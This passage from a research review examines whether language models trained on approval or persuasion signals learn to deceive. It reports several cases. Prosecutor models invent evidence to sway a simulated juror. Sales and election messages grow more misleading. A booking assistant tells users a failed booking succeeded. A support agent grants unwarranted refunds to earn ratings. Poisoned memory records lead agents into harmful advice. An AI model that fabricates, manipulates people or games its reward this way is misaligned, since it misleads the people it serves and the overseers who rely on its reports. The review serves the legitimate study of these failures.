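| Elections | +2.41 | +3.04 | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Social media | +5.44 | +7.51 | +2.82 | +2.43 |

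A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked each message for certain kinds of harm. The next table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
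| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, whichever training method the researchers used. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than this by pairing gains and harms from different models or training methods. Its 6.3 per cent gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but its 14 per cent rise in deception comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

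Qwen's social media posts show the clearest trade-off between popularity and accuracy. They gained the most likes of any combination, but the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's posts also became more popular, yet their disinformation fell by more than a quarter under text feedback, so a model can become more popular without producing more disinformation. In the sales task, Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its sales hardly improved, a poor trade-off even for the seller.

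El and Zou's definitions of harm were broad. The judge counted any number missing from the source as disinformation, even if it was true. One flagged post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. Populism meant charged language such as "fight for the people", which many voters would consider normal in a campaign. When the researchers checked 20 examples of each harm by hand, the judge's labels mostly matched theirs, but it missed four of the ten messages they thought encouraged unsafe behaviour.

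The effects are also small. Qwen's 57 per cent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the judge three times on each set of messages but seem to have trained each combination only once, so their error estimates leave out differences between training runs.

The harms that competition encouraged also depended on the audience. When the simulated people had only an age, sex, education, income and type of home area, the models' gains were mostly larger, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 of 20. Misrepresentation and populism still rose every time, while the other harms rose in some cases and fell in others.

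El and Zou also showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent, close to the result in the simulation. This shows that training made the model more persuasive to people, but not that deception caused the improvement. At a rate of 2.6 per cent, the judge would have flagged only one or two of the trained model's 49 descriptions. The significance calculation also treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people.

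When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Rewarding a model for changing minds

A year later, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor could use only the evidence on a fixed list, so the researchers could identify invented evidence more reliably than in an open debate. The reward was the change in the juror's belief over three exchanges, plus a small bonus for the correct format.

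Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model raised a sceptical juror's chance of convicting from 10 per cent to 59 per cent. After 100 training steps, it raised that chance to 96 per cent. Over the same period, the average number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. After training, the models also invented more claims in tasks they had not trained on, such as persuading a buyer to visit a house.

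Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most closely associated with a change of mind, but so was logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between them, so training could reinforce whichever tactic the model found most easily.

Wei and colleagues then looked for ways to keep the models persuasive without the deceit. They got the best results by combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a small number of honest examples and a penalty for misleading tactics. The small models then balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. These results are more encouraging than those of Williams and colleagues, but a penalty works only for tactics that the judge can recognise, as Byrd found with the spoofing agent.

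There is much less evidence from real markets. Wei and colleagues cite Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business run by AI agents, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used misleading tactics to get better prices from suppliers. This shows that a leading model may bargain dishonestly, but not that training on profits taught it to. There seems to be no public study of a language model that learned from its sales to real customers.

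### Feedback without retraining

A model that sees feedback on its earlier attempts can also exploit a signal without any change to its parameters. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one copy of GPT-3.5 revised college application essays, and a second copy scored them and suggested improvements. Both copies followed the same written criteria. Over five rounds, the second copy's scores rose and then levelled off, while human readers thought the essays had got worse by the last round.

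The gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores came more from the repeated exchange than from the judge's own preferences. A third copy of the model, which read each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap appeared when writer and judge could see the same number of past rounds, and was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Jane Pan and colleagues suspect that the shared history led both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its later essays improved according to human readers too. Jane Pan and colleagues also describe a parallel study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, in which a model rewrote tweets to get more engagement and the tweets became more toxic.

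Models in 2024 usually forgot such exchanges once a conversation ended, but newer agents often keep a record of past tasks and how well they went. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) followed a simulated customer service agent through 100 conversations. Its behaviour was stable until around the sixtieth. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

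Shao and colleagues also wrote records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance that made a poor choice look successful, and gave them to seven leading models. One medical agent, whose record favoured reassurance, advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average the models made a harmful choice in 71.8 per cent of cases with these records, and in none without them. Telling the models to treat the records as reference material and decide for themselves reduced the figure to 51.4 per cent. Because the records were deliberately misleading, these percentages show how easily a bad history can sway an agent, but not how often agents will build up such a history in normal use.

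### Exploiting, disobeying and knowing

There is strong evidence, from several research groups, training methods and model families, that language models learn to exploit approval and similar signals. OpenAI's update shows that a version of the problem can reach the public. Most of the experiments used small models and simulated people, so they provide little evidence of how common or serious the problem is in current products. Training on approval also does not always lead to exploitation. Wang and colleagues' models did not become more sycophantic, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

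There is moderate evidence that language models learn to exploit these signals in ways their instructions forbid. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the source, and Wei and colleagues limited theirs to the listed evidence. Both kinds of model sometimes broke these rules before training, and broke them more often afterwards. Byrd's trading agent, which learned to spoof, and the simulated recommenders that learned to polarise their users had no instructions against doing so. El and Zou did not train any models without the instruction, so their study can't show how much it helped. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that instructions still have some effect after training, at least when the reward also penalises breaking them.

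It is much less certain whether models exploit such signals knowingly. The booking assistant is the best example, because the model had the error message in its input when it told users that their booking had succeeded. But a model can have that information without planning to deceive. Training reinforced the false reply because it earned better ratings, and would have done so whether or not the model had a plan.

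Williams and colleagues asked one of their trained models to reason in private before it answered, to see whether it had a plan. It sometimes wrote about manipulating a user, but it nearly always justified this as for the user's own good, even when that meant misreading the conversation. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Tran and Yu found a similar mismatch in pricing models, which wrote about price wars but never started one.

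Wei and colleagues tested knowledge more directly by asking their models whether claims the models had invented were true. Some of these claims were deception, in the sense that the model could recognise them as false, and others were errors that it accepted as fact. As training went on, the fabrications became more obvious, yet the models became worse at recognising them, especially when asked in the middle of the trial. Much of the growth in fabrication may therefore come from confusion. But training a model to spot fabrications did not reliably make it more honest, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation.
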